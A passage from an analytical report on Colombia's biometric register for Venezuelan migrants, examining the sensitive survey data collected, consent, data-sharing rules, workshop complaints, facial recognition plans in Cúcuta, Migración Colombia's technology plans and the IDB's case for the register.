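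| Work | Current job and how the applicant found it, monthly income, type of contract, former job and pay in Venezuela |
| Experiences in Colombia | Discrimination and where it happened; crimes or violence suffered |

The 2021 warning was accurate about what the government would collect. The survey covered health, ethnicity and sexual life, all of which Law 1581 treats as sensitive.

The questions about contracts and income could also reveal undeclared work, as Karisma had feared. Applicants even had to give information about relatives in Venezuela, who had not authorised this and might later apply to enter Colombia themselves.

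Many of the questions are clearly useful for social policy, but Valdés and de Brigard point out that migrants have few ways to demand the services that were supposed to justify asking them. They urge migrants and their organisations to ask which policies the data have informed, whether those policies have a budget, and who is responsible for carrying them out.

### Who can obtain the data

When creating an account, each applicant authorised Migración Colombia to share her data with public and private bodies for public policymaking. She could not accept some recipients and refuse others.

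Other public bodies do not always need even this authorisation, because the consent exemption in article 10 of Law 1581, which covers a body's legal functions and court orders, also applies to them. Valdés and de Brigard correctly note that the article sets no limit on the type of data, but they omit its last sentence, which requires anyone who obtains data this way to comply with the rest of the law. The police could therefore ask for a permit holder's photograph to investigate a crime, but they would still have to respect the purpose principle when using it.

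Valdés and de Brigard also list laws that let particular bodies, including the prison service, banks, insurers and pension administrators, access biometric data. Not all of these laws clearly apply to the register. The provision on banks and insurers, for example, concerns people enrolled in social security and covers biometric data held by the civil registry, which mainly keeps records on Colombian citizens.

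Oversight is weaker than it would be for a company, because the SIC cannot fine Migración Colombia. According to Valdés and de Brigard, only the Procuraduría handles complaints about public bodies, but article 23 of the law also requires the SIC to refer a case to the Procuraduría if it notices a possible breach by a public authority.

Migrants can also go to court themselves. The constitution gives everyone the right to see and correct the information that public bodies hold about them. The 2023 guide explains how to file a *tutela*, a claim that asks a judge to protect a constitutional right.

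### What migrants said at Karisma's workshops

In 2022, Karisma held workshops in Bogotá and Medellín with Venezuelan migrants and representatives of organisations that support them. Participants had more trouble with errors and access than with surveillance. Some described their own applications and others cases they had helped with. Valdés and de Brigard grouped the complaints by theme but did not count them, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

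The cost of travel was one obstacle for applicants, who had to make one trip for the biometric appointment and another to collect the card. Most centres were in larger towns, and people in remote areas could not always afford the journeys. Human Rights Watch and the UN humanitarian office, OCHA, had reported similar difficulties with the 2018 registration drive, so the government had reason to expect them.

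Some participants said officials dealt with the distance by giving permits to third parties, without checking that the holder ever received the card. Valdés and de Brigard knew of no formal complaints about this but warned that someone could use another person's permit. That would also undermine a system that takes fingerprints partly to make sure each permit belongs to the right person.

Participants also described permits with errors. When a holder asked for a correction, the new card often had the same error. If an error makes the permit differ from the holder's other documents, she can lose a job or a place in a health plan. These errors and the repeated biometric appointments suggest that the agency was collecting more data than it could reliably manage.

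Participants also complained that public bodies were failing to match their databases, so health services and Sisbén turned away people who were entitled to help. The government acknowledged a related problem in a 2022 policy paper, CONPES 4100, which found that information on Venezuelan migrants was scattered across institutions. The complaint complicates the case against data sharing, because the people turned away needed the state to share more data, or at least to confirm to a clinic that their permits were valid. A clinic can get that confirmation without seeing a patient's sexual orientation or income.

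Participants reported hostile treatment by some officials and said that some trans people had difficulty completing biometric registration or meeting the Statute's conditions. The guide does not explain what caused these difficulties. Possible causes include officials' prejudice and a mismatch between a person's appearance and their Venezuelan documents.

Despite these problems, Valdés and de Brigard called the Statute an advance because it gave Venezuelans legal status and the right to work. They proposed six principles for any identity system: inclusion, non-discrimination, digital security, privacy, sustainability and the rule of law. Under the non-discrimination principle, which is the most relevant to the survey, a state should not ask migrants for more information than it asks of its own citizens, or for information that does not help it design policies that benefit them.

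### A small survey of permit holders in 2024

Corporación Cambio Sostenible, another Colombian organisation, studied the same issues between April and October 2024. *Faces and Rights* (Rigual Cótua, 2025) describes an online survey of 31 permit holders and 20 interviews with officials (including staff of Migración Colombia and the Ombudsman's Office), academics and people from civil society and international organisations.

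In the survey of 31 permit holders, 19 (61.3%) did not remember signing an informed consent form, and 26 (83.9%) felt that Colombia treated Venezuelans unequally compared with other groups. Even with a random sample of this size, the true figure for the first question could plausibly lie anywhere between about 44% and 76%. The organisation did not choose its respondents at random, because it had trouble reaching migrants and relied on local facilitators and organisations that migrants already trusted. This may have favoured people with complaints or an interest in their rights.

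The question about consent is also hard to interpret. Applicants gave their authorisation by accepting a statement on a screen, in some cases three years earlier, so many who had agreed would not remember signing a form. This doesn't mean that the agency failed to ask, but it does suggest that the request made little impression on them, which is a problem if consent is meant to ensure that people understand what they are agreeing to.

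Rigual Cótua also writes that only Venezuelan migrants have to provide biometric data. This is wrong as a general statement, since Colombians give fingerprints for a passport. The survey or the lack of an alternative could still justify the respondents' sense of unequal treatment.

The study lends some support to Karisma's argument about consent but provides little information about how the agency uses the data. Cambio Sostenible presented its preliminary findings to the Ombudsman's Office, whose representatives agreed that the consent procedure needed a review and that the state should use the biometric data only to regularise migrants' status. This agreement did not change the rules because the Ombudsman's Office does not run the register.

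### Facial recognition cameras in Cúcuta

The most direct evidence of a plan to use migrants' faces for policing comes from Cúcuta, a city on the Venezuelan border. Rodríguez (2023) reported in *Cúcuta venezolanos serán incluidos en el sistema de reconocimiento facial* that the mayor, Jorge Acevedo, had announced cameras that would identify faces using Migración Colombia's data. The article is dated September 2023, but Acevedo took office in January 2024, so he probably made the announcement after the article's stated date.

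Acevedo said the agency's software held "more than 5 million faces" of Venezuelans. That figure is well above even the roughly 2.8 million Venezuelans in Colombia, so the register cannot be the only source. The mayor may have exaggerated, or the agency may have combined the register with records of earlier permits and border crossings. He did say the system would cover people who regularly cross the border as well as residents of Cúcuta. At the error rate assumed earlier, a search through 5 million faces would return five wrong matches on average.

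Accounts differ on what the city bought. In Rodríguez's article, Acevedo describes about 250 cameras that read number plates and mentions facial recognition separately. According to the news site ALnavío, he said the city had acquired more than 250 cameras for identifying faces and that some had already recorded Venezuelan migrants. The interior minister, Juan Fernando Cristo, presented the system as a way to improve security and integrate migrants more effectively, but neither article explains how the cameras would help with integration.

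The announcements show that the authorities intended to use Migración Colombia's facial data, probably including the register. They do not show that the searches took place, because a camera can record a person without software matching her face to a database. The plan still supports an important part of Karisma's warning. The decree did not list policing among the register's purposes, but within about three years of the register's opening, a mayor proposed using the agency's data to monitor the streets.

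The city or the police could argue that article 10 allows this, because preventing crime is one of their legal functions. That argument would be easier to defend for a photograph of one suspect than for continuous access to the faces of millions of people, almost none of whom are suspects.

### Migración Colombia's technology plans

Migración Colombia was still trying to expand its biometric equipment in 2026. Its *Plan Estratégico de Tecnologías de Información* (2026), dated April, includes the planned purchase of a matching engine and mobile system for fingerprints, faces and irises. The agency had asked for similar functions in its 2020 tender. The new plan suggests that it either never received all of them or needed to replace them.

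The agency describes the purpose as "verification". That may mean 1:1 comparison, but Migración Colombia also uses the word for its enforcement work, checking whether foreigners have legal status and are complying with migration law. A mobile device would suit that work and would have been useful in the joint operations with the police that President de la Espriella ordered four months later.

The plan also shows that the agency's main software, PLATINUM, handles both permits and enforcement. It has one module for permits, another for checks and sanction proceedings, and a third for border control that includes a link to the police. The agency assigns user roles that control what each employee can see. These roles are a weaker barrier than the separate databases and separate authority that Karisma had requested, because the agency can change them internally. The plan does not prove that an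 officer preparing a sanction can open someone's survey answers.

A table in the plan lists 37 connections through which the agency exchanges data with other organisations. They include:

- the police, the prosecution service and the financial intelligence unit;
- the tax authority, the health ministry and the child-welfare institute;
- pension administrators, a mobile wallet company and the credit bureaus Experian and TransUnion;
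- the migration authorities of Argentina, Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Peru, and a connection with the Dominican Republic.

The table names these organisations but does not specify the data each one sends or receives. Some connections probably help permit holders. A bank that can confirm a permit number is more likely to open an account, and the health ministry needs to know who is entitled to insurance. The police connection could be for arrest warrants, border alerts or something broader. Because the published list omits the types of data, a migrant cannot know which organisations have received hers.

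Valdés and de Brigard warned in 2023 that Colombia's data collection could be a first step towards a regional surveillance system. The connections with other Latin American countries could be used to exchange data for such a system, but they also have ordinary uses. For example, Colombia excludes people who have already obtained asylum elsewhere, and checking this may require another government's help.

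The table lists no US agency. It does include Global Entry, a US programme for pre-approved travellers, but that concerns people who apply to join. Records from the register could still reach US authorities by other routes, such as the police or an agreement between the two governments.

Migración Colombia's last two plans cite the same legal basis for sharing data with other public bodies. The *Plan Estratégico de Tecnología de la Información* (2025) and the 2026 plan both cite Decree 235 of 2010, which regulates such exchanges, and Law 1581.

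The 2026 plan partly supports Karisma's concerns about security. Migración Colombia reports that its technology office has lost control over the agency's information systems and infrastructure because low pay drives specialists away and it has too few staff to provide support around the clock. It has hired outside companies to fill the gaps, but it loses their knowledge when the contracts end. The agency also says that it tests its systems for vulnerabilities. It rates the probability of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its data as very low, which is hard to reconcile with its account of the staffing problem.

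In an interview with the researcher Neira for a book about migrants in transit, an agency official denied that the agency's use of biometrics violated human rights, arguing that Colombia had signed international agreements to protect people's data and rights. The interview was about iris recognition, not the register. Signing an agreement commits a government to protecting data but is not evidence that it does so.

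### The Inter-American Development Bank's case for the register

The Inter-American Development Bank has made the strongest case that the register helped migrants. In 2026, members of its operations team described Colombia as a model for other countries. According to Biometric Update's *Colombia's biometric migrant program offers model for inclusion*, they argued that biometric identity, legal status and shared data together gave Venezuelans access to services and formal jobs.

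By April 2023 the register had 2.46 million pre-registrations and 2.09 million biometric enrolments, so about 85% of those who started had given their biometric data, up from just under half in November 2021. More than 1.4 million migrants joined the national health insurance system, and schools enrolled over 500,000 Venezuelan children a year between 2021 and 2023. The International Organization for Migration estimated that Venezuelans had contributed US$529 million in taxes by 2024. The IDB says that ministries use up-to-date information from the register to plan budgets and staffing, which is the purpose the government gave for creating it.

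The IDB supported the reform with a US$300 million loan, so it is not a neutral observer. More importantly, the figures do not separate the effect of biometrics from that of legal status. A 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council attributes access to health care and education to the permit itself and does not mention biometrics. If Colombia had issued the same permit after an ordinary document check, many of these people would presumably have found work and joined the health system too.

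Biometrics may still have contributed. The PEP was easy to forge, so employers and banks had reason to distrust it. A more reliable document could have made them more willing to accept Venezuelans. A register without duplicates is also more useful for planning. But the permit's security printing and a database of valid permit numbers could have solved much of the forgery problem without biometrics.

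A better test would compare people with legal status who were biometrically enrolled with those who were not. PEP holders are one possible group, because they had the right to work before the 2021 register existed. Researchers could compare their wages and health insurance before and after they switched to the new permit. An improvement would suggest that the new system added something beyond legal status, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of biometrics from that of a longer permit and a better card. Biometric Update reports no such comparison.

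The evidence for sharing data is somewhat better, because the workshop participants described what happened when databases did not match. Migración Colombia also relies on linked data for its monthly estimates of the Venezuelan population, which draw on records from the Statute, other permits and border crossings. To avoid counting anyone twice, it has to link each person's records, but not their survey answers.
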